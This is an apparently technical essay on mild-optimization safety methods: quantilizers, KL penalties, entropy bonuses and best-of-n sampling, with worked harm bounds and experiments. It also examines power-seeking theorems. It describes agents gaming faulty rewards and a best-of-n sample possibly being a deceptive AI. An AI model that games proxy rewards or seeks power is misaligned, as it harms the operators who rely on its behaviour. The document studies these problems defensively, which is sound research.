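Rewarding variety can also lead an agent away from its goal. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this with a two-decision task. The agent first chooses between a good branch and a bad one, then picks a number between −1 and 1. On the good branch, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns a reward of 1, and any other number earns −20. On the bad branch, every number earns −1.

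A perfect agent takes the good branch and earns 1. With an entropy bonus of weight β = 1, however, the bad branch has the higher total. There the agent can spread its choice over the whole range, which gives an entropy of ln 2 = 0.69 nats and a total of −0.31. On the good branch it must stay within a range of width 0.2, which gives an entropy of ln 0.2 = −1.61 nats and a total of −0.61. (Entropy over a continuous range can be negative.) The difference in entropy outweighs the two-point difference in reward, so the optimal policy takes the bad branch about 58% of the time. The good branch has the higher total only if β is below about 0.87.

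This is a flaw in the objective, so more training does not fix it. Zhang and colleagues prove that one can add such traps to a task with continuous actions and make the best policy under an entropy bonus as bad as the original task's worst policy, without changing the truly best policy.

They observed similar failures in simulations of a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot, where soft actor-critic did worse than proximal policy optimization. When the vehicle began to leave its path, only a narrow range of steering and braking commands could bring it back. The bonus made states further off the path look attractive because the agent could act more freely there. To check the cause, they made soft actor-critic ignore the bonus wherever it strongly distorted the estimated value of actions. This largely corrected the vehicle's and the quadrotor's behaviour, which is better evidence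 against the bonus than the comparison between algorithms. In three other tasks, including the one with the wall, soft actor-critic did better than proximal policy optimization.

### Language models that improve with less entropy

Some language models improve when training deliberately lowers their entropy. *One-shot Entropy Minimization* (2025) credits Agarwal and colleagues with the first study of this approach in the later stages of language-model training. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) rewarded models only for low entropy, without using correct answers, and their scores rose on mathematics and science benchmarks. Some of the largest gains came from models that had scored near zero because they struggled to follow instructions, so part of the improvement may come from following instructions better rather than reasoning better.

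Cui and colleagues propose that early in training, a model's confidence is a good guide to whether it is right, so making it more confident raises its accuracy by using knowledge it already has. This explanation fits the evidence for exploration. However, Petrenko and colleagues note that entropy collapse tends to improve a model's first answer while reducing the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds. Confidence also becomes a worse guide as training continues. Jin and colleagues found that the gap in probability between correct and incorrect answers narrowed, and that an entropy bonus reduced this narrowing.

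Rewarding a model for its own certainty can also fail. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports that models trained on entropy-based rewards collapsed into short responses with far fewer of the words that signal reasoning. A KL constraint prevented a different collapse, in which responses reached the maximum length.

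## What does anchoring to a trusted policy guarantee?

An anchor can guarantee that the agent does at most a fixed multiple of the harm the trusted policy would do. A quantilizer sets this multiple directly, while with a KL penalty it depends on the penalty weight and the range of the reward. A limit on KL divergence alone gives much weaker protection against rare disasters.

### How a quantilizer works

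Jessica Taylor proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper, which MIRI's *New paper* summarizes. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked.) The agent needs a reference policy π₀, a proxy reward and a fraction q between 0 and 1. It ranks the actions from highest to lowest proxy reward and goes down the list until the actions it has passed have a total probability of q under the reference policy. It discards the rest and draws one of the remaining actions in proportion to their reference probabilities:

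π(a) = π₀(a)/q for the actions it keeps, and 0 for all others

An action that straddles the cut-off gets only the probability left over. With q = 1, the agent imitates the reference policy. As q approaches zero, it ends up choosing the best-scoring action that the reference policy ever takes.

The formula shows at once that no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the reference policy. A limit on harm follows. Let c(a) be the cost of each action, which is never negative and which the proxy may miss entirely. Then

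E[c(a)] under π = Σ π(a) c(a) ≤ Σ [π₀(a)/q] c(a) = (1/q) × E[c(a)] under π₀

A 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the expected cost of its reference policy, and a 0.01-quantilizer at most 100 times. These bounds hold even if the operator does not know which actions are costly.

In the disk-space example, the 900 destructive commands have the highest proxy reward, so the quantilizer keeps all of them. Their total probability under the trusted policy is one in a million, and quantilizing at q = 0.1 raises it tenfold, to one in 100,000. The rest of the time, the agent picks harmless commands. If these freed different amounts of space, it would choose almost entirely among the ten that freed the most.

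### Why quantilizing is optimal

Taylor also proved that no other policy does better when the operator knows only that the cost is never negative and averages at most k under the trusted policy π₀. For any policy π, the worst case puts the entire cost on the action a whose probability π raises by the largest factor relative to π₀. That action can cost up to k/π₀(a) without breaking the limit on the average, so the agent's expected cost is then k times π(a)/π₀(a).

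To guarantee an expected cost of at most k/q, a policy must therefore keep every ratio at or below 1/q. A quantilizer earns the most proxy reward possible under that cap by raising the ratios of the best actions to 1/q until the probabilities sum to 1.

The proof also shows that a policy loses the guarantee if it ever takes an action that the reference policy never takes, because the ratio and the worst-case cost are then infinite. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, points out that this affects agents that choose a single action by adding a score for imitation to the proxy reward. When actions lie in a continuous range, any one action has zero probability under the reference policy, so these agents have no guarantee.

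*Another view of quantilizers* treats the cost as the amount by which the proxy overestimates an action's true value. The theorem then applies to any proxy that is roughly right on average for the trusted policy's actions, even if it is very wrong about unusual ones. The agent's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus k/q, and the operator can choose q to maximize this lower bound.

Suppose the proxy rewards of the trusted policy's actions are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the proxy overestimates the actions' true rewards by 0.005 on average.

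| q | Average proxy reward | Largest expected overestimate | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.495 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.5 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.9995 | 5 | −4.0 |

Going from q = 1 to q = 0.1 nearly doubles the guaranteed reward. Below that, the proxy reward barely rises while the possible loss grows tenfold at each step. An operator who watches only the proxy would see improvement at every step down the table. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticizes q as a knob that seems to improve performance "until (possibly sudden) failure".

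Best-of-n sampling, a common method for language models, comes close to quantilizing. The model writes n answers, and a reward model picks the one with the highest score. An answer can win only if it is among the n samples, so its probability rises by a factor of at most n. Best-of-10 therefore has the same cost limit as a 0.1-quantilizer, but it earns less proxy reward within that limit, as the optimality theorem implies. In the example above, it averages 10/11, or 0.91, against 0.95 for the quantilizer.

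### What a KL penalty guarantees

A KL penalty also caps every action, provided that the proxy reward has a known range. Let the reward lie between 0 and R. With its normalizing total Z written out, the optimal policy is

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(r(a)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(b) exp(r(b)/β)

No reward is negative, so every exponential in Z is at least 1. Z is their average under the reference policy, so it is at least 1 too. The exponential in the numerator is at most exp(R/β), and dividing by Z can't increase it. So no action becomes more than exp(R/β) times as likely as under the reference policy, and the expected cost is at most exp(R/β) times the reference policy's.

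The table applies this limit to the disk-space agent, for which R = 1.

| Penalty weight β | Largest factor exp(1/β) | Guaranteed limit on destructive share | Actual destructive share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 in a million | 1.6 in a million |
| 0.25 | 55 | 55 in a million | 7.4 in a million |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 2.2% | 0.015% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | none | 2.2% |

The actual shares are lower because the trusted policy's commands already earn 0.5. An operator who knows the trusted policy's average proxy reward r̄ can use the tighter limit exp((R − r̄)/β), since Z is at least exp(r̄/β). In this example, this limit matches the actual shares almost exactly.

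This guarantee covers errors that the adversarial theorem of Brekelmans and colleagues does not. If a destructive command is really worth −10 and the proxy assigns it 1, the overestimate is 11, which is too large for their theorem to cover at β = 0.25. The expected overestimate under the trusted policy is only 0.000011. The anchored agent's expected overestimate is at most 55 times that, or about 0.0006.

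Choosing β takes more care than choosing q, because halving q doubles the largest factor, while halving β squares it. A penalty weight of 0.43 gives the same limit as q = 0.1, and 0.22 the same as q = 0.01. The factor also depends on R, so rescaling the reward without rescaling β changes the guarantee, and there is no guarantee if the reward has no upper limit. A quantilizer uses only the ranking of the actions, so its limit doesn't depend on the size of the scores.

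### Why a KL budget is weaker

A developer can instead set a fixed limit on the KL divergence and let the agent maximize the proxy within it. This protects less against rare disasters, because KL divergence is an average over the agent's actions. The agent can follow the trusted policy most of the time and use all of the allowed divergence on one rare kind of action.

To find out how far this can go, take an event that has probability ε under the reference policy and p under the agent's policy. Sort the actions into those that cause the event and those that do not. Treating each group as a single outcome can only lower the divergence, so

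KL(π‖π₀) ≥ p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln[(1 − p)/(1 − ε)]

The two sides are equal if the agent keeps the reference's relative probabilities within each group. A budget of δ nats therefore allows any p for which the right-hand side is at most δ. *Improved Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with KL Uncertainty Sets* (2026) derives a slightly simpler version for a single outcome, with ε − p in place of the last term.

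Let ε be one in a million. At p = 0.179, the first term is 0.179 × 12.10 = 2.16 and the second is 0.821 × (−0.197) = −0.16, for a total of 2.00 nats. A budget of 2 nats can therefore raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event to about 18%. The disk-space agent would use the budget this way, because only the destructive commands have a higher proxy reward than the trusted policy's usual choices. The budget has the same effect as a penalty weight of about 0.041, well inside the range where the anchor's protection collapses.

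Making the event rarer under the trusted policy helps little. If its probability were one in a billion instead of one in a million, a divergence of 2 nats would still let the agent raise it to 11%, because the divergence contains only the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies' probabilities. If every ratio were capped instead, the agent's maximum probability for the event would also fall a thousandfold.

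A safe policy and a dangerous one can therefore have the same divergence from the trusted policy. Papers often give the divergence of best-of-n sampling as ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 1.40 nats for n = 10. A limit of 1.40 nats allows the probability of a one-in-a-million event to rise to 13%, but best-of-10 cannot raise it above one in 100,000. The formula can also be far above the true divergence. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives an example in which the formula grows without limit as n increases, while the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats.

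A small KL budget gives useful protection when the harm from any single action is limited. If that harm is always between 0 and C, the agent's expected harm exceeds the reference's by at most C√(KL/2). This bound is an instance of the inequalities in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024). At 0.02 nats, the increase is at most a tenth of C. At 2 nats, the bound is C, which the increase could never exceed anyway.

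Other measures of divergence are more sensitive than KL to rare events. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak to stop a language model from exploiting errors in a learned reward. They add a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which depends on the average of the ratio π(a)/π₀(a) instead of the average of its logarithm. They prove that their method can compete with any policy that the training data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. The next table shows how far an agent can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million event under three limits of comparable size.

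| Limit on the agent's policy | Highest probability of the event |
|---|---|
| Average of ln(π/π₀) at most 2 (a KL budget) | 18% |
| Average of π/π₀ at most exp(2) (a χ² budget) | 0.25% |
| Every π/π₀ at most exp(2) (a quantilizer's cap) | 7.4 in a million |

### The KL penalty as Bayesian inference

The reading that Korbak and colleagues give of the KL penalty, with the reference policy as the prior belief and the reward as evidence, helps to explain why a penalty fails so abruptly. In Bayesian inference, evidence multiplies the odds of a hypothesis, which means that it adds to their logarithm. Taking the logarithm of the anchored agent's ratio of destructive to harmless commands gives the same rule:

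ln(new odds) = ln(prior odds) + (difference in reward)/β

The prior odds of one to a million have a logarithm of −13.8. The reward difference of 0.5, divided by β, adds only 2 to this at β = 0.25 and 5 at β = 0.1, which is too little to offset the prior. The two terms cancel at β = 0.5/13.8, so the destructive share passes one half when β falls below about 0.036.

Halving β has the same effect as counting the evidence from the proxy reward twice. It makes the agent rely more on the proxy without making the proxy more reliable. An agent that uses its previous policy as the reference drifts because every update counts the same proxy reward again.

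A quantilizer fits the same scheme, but its evidence only rules actions in or out. It conditions the reference policy on an action being in the top q fraction, which removes some actions and leaves the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. Korbak and colleagues describe filtering a language model's outputs this way, by discarding unacceptable samples and drawing again.

They also distinguish two ways training can go wrong. The developer may specify a bad target policy because of a bad prior or misleading evidence, or training may not reach the target. The limit exp(R/β) holds for the target policy, which a real agent only approximates.

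Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on choosing β. It also does not explain why, in practice, the average reward rises roughly as the square root of the KL divergence during training.

### Experiments

*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) reports an early test of quantilizing in a small simulated grid. One tile displayed a reward of 1 but was worth nothing, and up to four other tiles were worth 0.9. An ordinary learning agent settled on the faulty tile. With four good tiles, its true reward averaged 0.009 over 100 runs, while quantilizers averaged between 0.67 and 0.77, depending on their threshold. With one good tile, the quantilizers averaged between 0.05 and 0.38. They sampled uniformly from the high-scoring tiles instead of from a trusted policy, so their success depended on good tiles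 outnumbering bad ones.

Carey tested quantilizers in three modified video-game and control tasks, using human demonstrations as the reference. Each task had a proxy reward that an agent could exploit.

| Task | Proxy reward | How the maximizing agent exploited it | Human demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill without finishing | 901 |
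| Hopper | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | 3,835 |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers | 380 |

Agents earned true reward for finishing quickly in Mountain Car and for staying up and moving forward in Hopper. In Video Pinball, the true reward was the game score minus a penalty for time the ball spent trapped. To build each quantilizer, Carey ranked the demonstrations by proxy reward and trained a neural network to imitate the top fraction q, for values of q from 0.5 down to 0.01. He compared these agents with one that imitated all the demonstrations and one that maximized the proxy, using five random seeds.

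The quantilizers beat the maximizing agent on true reward in all three tasks, but they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in Mountain Car and Video Pinball. In Hopper, the 0.01-quantilizer did substantially better than imitation, but the quantilizers with larger q did not.

These results do not match the theory closely. Only Video Pinball satisfied the conditions of Taylor's theorem, yet quantilizing worked best in Hopper. One possible reason is a shortage of data. At q = 0.01, a quantilizer has about 38 demonstrations to imitate in Hopper, 9 in Mountain Car and 4 in Video Pinball. Carey notes that the guarantee applies to an exact quantilizer, and his agents only approximated one from a sample.

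Later tests have focused on best-of-n sampling. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies the point where more selection starts to reduce the true reward and presents an algorithm for finding it. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) tested a 3-billion-parameter language model with up to 512 candidate answers. Lowering the scores of unfamiliar answers prevented overoptimization better than three methods that soften the selection, including one based on the χ² divergence. This suggests that an operator who can tell where the proxy is unreliable should use that information as well as limit how hard the agent optimizes.

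### What the guarantees assume

Each of these limits is a multiple of the trusted policy's expected harm, so that harm has to be low. If careful administrators destroyed data 1% of the time, a 0.1-quantilizer could do so 10% of the time. *Embedded Agency* raises the questions of where trusted distributions would come from and how anyone would estimate their expected error.

The guarantee also weakens if the trusted policy is safe only because the hidden benefits of some actions offset the hidden harms of others, since a quantilizer may discard the beneficial actions and keep the harmful ones. Carey proves that if the proxy can underestimate an action by up to u, the quantilizer's guaranteed reward falls by a further (1 − q)u/q. With q = 0.1 and u = 0.1, that is 0.9, enough to eliminate the best guarantee in the example above. If hidden benefits have no limit, only exact imitation retains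 a guarantee. If instead the hidden harm of each action is limited and the hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitating or maximizing outright, never from a quantilizer in between.

Another assumption is that harm adds up over actions. Suppose administrators delete an old backup in 1% of decisions and an original file that has a backup in another 1%. Data is lost only if both are deleted. If successive choices are independent, the trusted policy deletes the backup and then the original once in 10,000 pairs of decisions. A 0.1-quantilizer that ranks both commands highly can do each 10% of the time, which makes the harmful pair 100 times as likely instead of 10. Over ten decisions, the factor can reach ten billion. A KL penalty has the same weakness, because rewards add up over a sequence, so R grows with the sequence's length.

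The operator could quantilize whole plans instead of single commands, which keeps the factor at 10 for the entire plan. But a plan with ten decisions then has an average factor of only 1.26 per decision, so the agent can hardly improve on the administrators. Taylor identified repeated decisions as a weakness of ordinary quantilizers.

Finally, rare harm has to be tolerable. If an agent makes a million decisions a day and one in 100,000 is destructive, it will destroy data about ten times a day, compared with once under the trusted policy. A company with good backups may accept that. Where a single failure would be catastrophic, multiplying a small probability by ten may be unacceptable, and the guarantee offers no way to get below the trusted policy's own rate.

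A related dispute concerns whether a quantilizer would remain a quantilizer. *Embedded Agency* objects that a quantilizing agent has no special reason to preserve its method when it improves itself or builds another agent. MIRI answers that a quantilizer is unlikely to hand its decisions to a maximizer if that action has very low probability under the reference policy. The 1/q limit supports this answer for any single decision, but it is less reassuring about a long series of small modifications that each look ordinary.

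### Does a quantilizer gain anything over its reference?

*Quantilizers and Generative Models* objects that a quantilizer is more dangerous than its reference policy exactly to the extent that it is more capable. For example, sampling once from a language model that imitates good human scientists gives the work of an ordinary scientist, which is safe but will not solve problems beyond human ability. Choosing the best of very many samples may give the work of a scientist more brilliant than any alive, or of a deceptive AI posing as one. Both outcomes are rare under the reference policy, and lowering q makes both more likely.

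The method also takes a lot of compute. At q = 0.001, an agent that works by sampling needs about 1,000 attempts per decision, and the resulting selection is only as strong as choosing the better half about ten times in a row. According to this objection, developers might do better to train a larger model.

One commenter replies that quantilizers are meant to be safer than an agent that maximizes the proxy, not safer than the model they sample from. They are meant for cases where the reference policy is actually safe and the task needs only mild selection. The commenter also suggests reducing the computation by training a second model on the selected outputs, which is essentially how Carey built his quantilizers.

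The objection holds for achievements that the reference policy almost never produces, because the same factor 1/q limits both successes and disasters. But it is too strong as a general claim, because mild selection can gain a lot at little risk when good actions are common under the reference policy. In the example with evenly spread rewards, a 0.1-quantilizer raised the average proxy reward from 0.5 to 0.95, while the largest expected overestimate rose from 0.005 to 0.05.

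Another commenter warns that the guarantee disappears if the hidden harm from an action has no upper limit. Taylor's theorem requires only that the average harm under the reference policy be small, but an operator can rarely verify that average when one rare action might be extremely harmful. If an action with a probability of one in a million causes 10 million units of harm, it adds 10 units to the average, and an operator who observed 1,000 decisions would have a 99.9% chance of never seeing it.

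## Does randomness by itself make an agent safer?

Randomness alone does not make an agent safer. It helps if most of the agent's options are safe, or if an opponent would exploit a predictable choice. Neither condition holds in the disk-space example, where a completely random agent destroys data 90% of the time.

### The uniform quantilizer

The bound on a quantilizer's expected cost holds for any reference policy, including the uniform one. A uniform quantilizer picks with equal probability from the top-scoring fraction q of all actions, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times the expected cost of choosing uniformly at random from all actions.

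That limit offers no protection if random actions are harmful. At q = 0.1, the limit on the share of the disk-space agent's actions that are destructive is 10 × 90%, or 900%, which rules nothing out because a share can't exceed 100%. The agent keeps 100 of the commands with the highest proxy reward, all of them destructive, so it always destroys data. The same happens at every q up to 0.9.

A 0.1-quantilizer based on the trusted policy uses the same rule and proxy as the uniform quantilizer, but it destroys data only once in 100,000 decisions. It can also be less random, because it may choose almost entirely among ten commands, while the uniform one chooses among 100.

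A uniform reference policy is adequate when harmful actions are rare in the list. If only one of the 1,000 commands were destructive, a uniform 0.1-quantilizer would run it at most 1% of the time.

### How much harm a given entropy requires

A high entropy can also make harm unavoidable. To see why, split the disk-space agent's choice into two stages. It first decides whether to run a destructive command, with probability p, and then decides which command of that kind to run. The entropies of the two stages add up:

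H(π) = h(p) + p × (entropy among destructive commands) + (1 − p) × (entropy among harmless commands)

Here h(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p) is the entropy of the first stage. There are 900 destructive commands and 100 harmless ones, so the other two entropies are at most ln 900 and ln 100. Therefore

H(π) ≤ h(p) + p ln 900 + (1 − p) ln 100

An agent that never destroys data has p = 0 and an entropy of at most ln 100, or 4.61 nats. Higher entropy requires some destructive commands. At p = 0.342, the three terms are 0.64, 2.33 and 3.03, which add up to 6 nats, so a policy with 6 nats of entropy must destroy data at least 34% of the time.

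| Entropy of the policy (nats) | Smallest possible destructive share |
|---|---|
| 4.61 | 0% |
| 5 | 6.7% |
| 5.5 | 19% |
| 6 | 34% |
| 6.5 | 55% |
| 6.91 | 90% |

These figures are for the most careful policy at each entropy. An agent that maximizes the proxy while keeping its entropy at 6 nats would run only destructive commands, because it can reach up to 6.80 nats by choosing among 900 of them. Some algorithms, such as soft actor-critic, can aim for a target entropy. An operator who set that target at 6 nats would rule out every safe policy.

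Low entropy does not guarantee safety either, since an agent that always deletes the same database has zero entropy.

If harmful commands are rare, high entropy instead limits the harm. With 10 destructive commands and 990 harmless ones, an entropy of 6.9 nats keeps the destructive share below about 2.5%, because the policy's divergence from the uniform policy, ln N − H, is only 0.008 nats. A policy with nearly maximal entropy has to behave almost like the uniform policy, so it is about as safe or as dangerous as choosing at random.

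### Random movements and random plans

Random behaviour can seem harmless because it rarely accomplishes anything. If a harmful scheme requires ten particular commands in a row, an agent that picks uniformly from 1,000 commands has a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of carrying it out in ten steps.

Random actions are much more likely to cause harm that takes one step than harm that takes many. If one command in 1,000 destroys data, an agent that issues 1,000 random commands has a 63% chance of running it at least once. Random actions are therefore tolerable where mistakes do little harm or can be reversed, but dangerous where a single mistake can do serious, lasting damage.

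An agent can also choose a whole plan at random and then carry it out competently. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) compare this to driving to a randomly chosen destination, and contrast it with turning the steering wheel at random. A driver who picks only the destination at random still stays on the road.

Choosing at random among plans changes only the parts in which the plans differ. Suppose the disk-space agent can free a large amount of space only after it runs one particular command that gives it administrator rights. An agent that issues a single random command will get these rights once in 1,000 tries. But every high-scoring plan includes this command, so an agent that picks at random among high-scoring plans will always get the rights.

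Everitt and colleagues ran into this problem when they extended quantilizing from single states to whole policies. If a state with a faulty high reward can be reached and left in many ways, many different policies score highly because they pass through it. Sampling among them changes the route, but the agent still visits the faulty state. They solve this by requiring the sampled policies to get their reward from separate sets of states. This version is purely theoretical, since the agent must first estimate the value of every fixed policy.

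An entropy bonus can produce either kind of randomness. For a single decision, it randomizes the action. In a task with many steps and predictable results, it makes the agent choose each whole plan with a probability proportional to exp(total reward/β). The agent may then choose high-reward plans most of the time, and randomizing among them doesn't remove what they have in common.

### Is a uniform quantilizer just an optimizer with limited output?

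One objection to quantilizers is that choosing at random from the best strategies is nearly the same as optimizing with a limited amount of output. A bit is one yes-or-no choice, so n bits can single out one strategy from 2ⁿ. According to this objection, an optimizer limited to n bits scores about as well as a quantilizer with q = 2⁻ⁿ, if either may have c extra bits, where c is a constant.

The first half of the argument shows that the quantilizer can match the optimizer. Suppose the quantilizer draws its strategies by generating long random bit strings and running them as programs. Such a string begins with any particular n-bit program with probability 2⁻ⁿ. The optimizer's best strategy therefore has a probability of at least roughly 2⁻ⁿ, and a quantilizer with q slightly below that keeps only strategies that score at least as well.

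The second half shows that the optimizer can match the quantilizer. A short program can reproduce a long pseudo-random list of strategies exactly. About one entry in 2ⁿ belongs to the top 2⁻ⁿ of all strategies, so the first such entry probably appears within a small multiple of 2ⁿ places, and stating its position takes about n bits. An optimizer with a few more than n bits can output the program and this position, so it can do at least as well as a typical draw by the quantilizer.

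According to the objection, quantilizers fail as a safety measure because limits on an AI's output had already proved unsatisfactory. The mathematics is sound for a reference distribution that favours short programs, but the conclusion depends on three further assumptions.

The choice of reference policy matters most. Ten bits are enough to name any of the 1,000 disk-space commands, so a 10-bit optimizer always destroys data, as does a uniform quantilizer with q = 2⁻¹⁰. But if the reference is the trusted policy, the same q raises the destructive share from one in a million to only about 0.1%. A destructive command can have a very short description even if careful administrators almost never use it, and in that case the first half of the argument fails.

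The argument is also only about scores, not harm. Suppose 100 commands have nearly equal top scores, and the highest-scoring one causes a disaster that its score doesn't reflect. The optimizer runs that command every time. A uniform quantilizer that keeps all 100 commands runs it 1% of the time. The two agents score almost equally well, but the optimizer causes the disaster 100 times as often.

Finally, the constant c is negligible only when n is large. A quantilizer with q = 0.001 corresponds to about 10 bits, and the program that generates the list may need many more. Even 20 extra bits would multiply the quantilizer's limit on expected harm by about a million. The equivalence is therefore most informative when q is extremely small, but a quantilizer offers little protection in that range.

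### Do agents that choose at random still seek power?

Turner and Tadepalli give another reason to doubt that randomness is enough. They prove that many ways of making decisions, including some that are partly random, tend to lead agents to gain power by keeping their options open.

Their main example is a simplified version of the video game Pac-Man with three final outcomes. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he survives and can get either a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes. Death is the best outcome in two of them and a fruit is best in the other four, so an agent that maximizes utility survives in two-thirds of the cases.

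The argument requires the agent's decision rule to be retargetable, which means that changing the agent's goals can redirect its choice. The agent does not have to be a perfect maximizer. Let A be a small set of outcomes and B a larger one. Suppose that for every utility function that makes the agent favour A, there are n ways of swapping utilities between outcomes that make it favour B, and that no two functions favouring A produce the same function after a swap. Turner and Tadepalli prove that among all the rearrangements of any utility function, at least n times as many then favour B as favour A, because each one that favours A comes with n others that favour B.

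The theorem covers Boltzmann-rational agents, which follow the same formula as an agent with an entropy bonus, with utility in place of reward. It also covers uniform quantilizers. The table shows Pac-Man's chance of survival under several rules. Each column represents two of the six orders.

| Decision rule | Death has utility 10 | Death has utility 5 | Death has utility 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximize utility | 0% | 100% | 100% |
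| Boltzmann, temperature 1 | 0.7% | 99.3% | over 99.9% |
| Boltzmann, temperature 10 | 49% | 69% | 81% |
| Uniform quantilizer, q = 2/3 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Choose an outcome at random | 67% | 67% | 67% |

Every row averages 67%. Randomness makes the choice depend less on the utilities, but the larger set of outcomes keeps its advantage.

These agents choose among outcomes and then reach them competently. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game about exploring a temple. Far more screens are possible outside the first room than inside it. An agent that picks a random screen to reach at step 1,000, and knows how to get there, will almost always leave the room. DQN, an older learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave, so no change of reward could get it to the other rooms.

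The theorem does not cover a quantilizer with a trusted reference policy. If the trusted policy ends in a fruit only once in a million games, a 0.1-quantilizer does so at most once in 100,000, however highly it scores the fruits. Swapping the utilities does not change the reference policy, so the agent is much harder to redirect.

### Objections to the power-seeking theorems

Counting utility functions does not predict what real agents will do. Thorstad (2024) objects in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that designers do not choose rewards by shuffling them at random. Most rearrangements of a moral person's values would favour mugging, insulting or murdering an old lady over helping her, but this is no reason to expect such a person to harm her. Thorstad also argues that showing that agents prefer to keep their options open falls well short of showing that they would disempower humanity.

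One of Thorstad's examples concerns an earlier theorem about optimal agents, which Turner and Tadepalli build on. In that theorem, most reward functions favour avoiding shutdown because it is a single state with no further options. Thorstad replaces shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. Dreamland offers more options than the rest of the environment, so by the same reasoning most reward functions favour going there.

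Defenders of the theorem therefore face a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would treat all of Dreamland as one outcome, counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour. If the agent would instead go to Dreamland, designers can easily make it harmless.

The example resembles the earlier problem of listing the same command several times. Counting outcomes can help us reason about unknown goals, but for an agent that chooses uniformly among outcomes, the count also determines how often it reaches each kind. If 997 Dreamland states were added to Pac-Man's three outcomes, such an agent would end up in Dreamland 99.7% of the time. Its safety would depend on how many harmless outcomes the designer had listed.

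In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) partly defends the link between goals and power. Tarsney considers agents that maximize expected utility but whose goals are unknown, with no outcome favoured in advance. An agent has more power if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. If one option allows everything that another does and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first. If that option extends the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

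Most real choices involve trade-offs, however, and Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of situations by power can predict these choices. Consider ten outcomes and two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The second lets it make one outcome three times as likely as each of the others. An agent that likes nine outcomes and dislikes one prefers the first option, because it guarantees an outcome the agent likes, while the second gives a 92% chance of one. An agent that likes only one outcome prefers the second option, because it gives a 25% chance of that outcome, while the first gives 11%. Which option offers more useful power therefore depends on the agent's goals.

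According to Tarsney, the results are more predictive if an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, because being able to bring about almost any outcome helps with almost any goal. They are less predictive in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power uses up resources and is risky.

These objections weaken the case that real agents will seek power by default, but they do not support the idea that randomness makes agents safer. Turner and Tadepalli list aligned agents and decision rules that cannot be redirected among the exceptions to their theory, and an entropy bonus produces neither.

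### When only a few rewards are wrong

Randomness can help a lot if errors are rare and good options are common. Everitt and colleagues prove this for an agent that can visit every state and stay in whichever one it chooses. Rewards range from 0 to 1, and they assume that at most a fraction f of the states have a faulty reward. They also assume that at least half of the states have a true reward of 0.5 or more, at least a tenth have 0.9 or more, and so on.

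The agent picks uniformly from the states whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. At least a fraction 1 − δ of all states pass. In the worst case, every faulty state passes and is really worth nothing, so the agent picks a faulty state with probability at most f/(1 − δ). Its average true reward is therefore at least

δ × [1 − f/(1 − δ)]

A higher threshold raises the reward of the good states that qualify but leaves fewer of them, so a random choice is more likely to land on a faulty state. The best compromise is δ = 1 − √f, which guarantees a true reward of (1 − √f)².

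| Share of states with a faulty reward | Best threshold | Guaranteed true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| 1% | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 10% | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.003 |

An agent that maximizes the observed reward can earn almost no true reward even in the first row, because a single faulty state may have the highest score. In the last row, where errors are as common as destructive commands are in the disk-space example, randomizing gives almost no protection.

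Everitt and colleagues stress that randomization "would achieve nothing" if faulty states occurred at random, because a fixed choice would then be faulty just as often as a random one. Randomizing helps because a maximizing agent looks for the errors that inflate its reward. They compare this to Quicksort, a sorting method that is fast on most lists but slow when the items start in certain orders. Shuffling the list first makes those orders unlikely.

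Safety also depends on whether the agent randomizes over actions or over the states they lead to. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state with a reward just below 1, and many others lead to a faulty state with an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0. With 1,000 actions, an agent that chooses among them by the Boltzmann formula reaches the good state at most 0.1% of the time, whatever its temperature, while an agent that picks uniformly between the two high-scoring states reaches the good one half the time.

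Their grid experiment shows the same difference. With four good tiles and one faulty tile, an agent using the Boltzmann formula earned an average true reward of only 0.11. The quantilizers averaged much more, close to the 0.72 expected from picking one of the five tiles at random, which yields 0.9 four times in five. But a quantilizer that settles on the faulty tile stays there, so results varied widely between runs.

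Everitt and colleagues speculate that quantilizing would also have helped in a boat-racing game where an agent learned to circle a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly, instead of finishing the race. Circling scored only about 20% more than winning, so an agent that accepted the lower score could have chosen from many winning strategies. Quantilizing would help only if winning strategies greatly outnumbered variations on circling.

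### When an opponent cannot see the choice
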